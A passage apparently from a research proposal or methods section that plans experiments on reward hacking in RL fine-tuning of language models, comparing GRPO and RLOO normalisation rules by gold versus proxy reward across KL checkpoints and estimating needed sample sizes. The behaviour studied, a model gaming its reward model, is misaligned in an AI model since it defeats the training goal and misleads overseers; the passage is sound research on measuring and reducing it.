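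The researchers would train with each rule at several learning rates until the gold reward had clearly fallen. They would save checkpoints at regular intervals of KL divergence and measure each one's raw proxy reward and gold reward. The gold reward would come from a judge that had no part in training the reward model and had been checked against human raters. They would repeat the experiment three or more times, each time with a newly trained reward model, to see whether a result depended on one model's particular errors.

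If the normalisation rules' gold-reward curves coincide when plotted against proxy reward and KL divergence, the rules differ only in speed. If one rule's gold reward reaches a higher peak, or begins to fall at a higher proxy reward and a greater divergence, that rule makes the reward model harder to exploit. Reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two win rates near 50 per cent takes about 1,600 judged prompts per rule, before allowing for variation between runs.

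Yao and colleagues' template reward would allow an easier first test. The researchers could lower RLOO's learning rate until its reward rose as slowly as GRPO's, then compare the hacking rates. They could also keep training GRPO until its reward matched RLOO's. If GRPO's hacking rate then rose to 67 per cent, its lower rate in the original comparison came from slower training.
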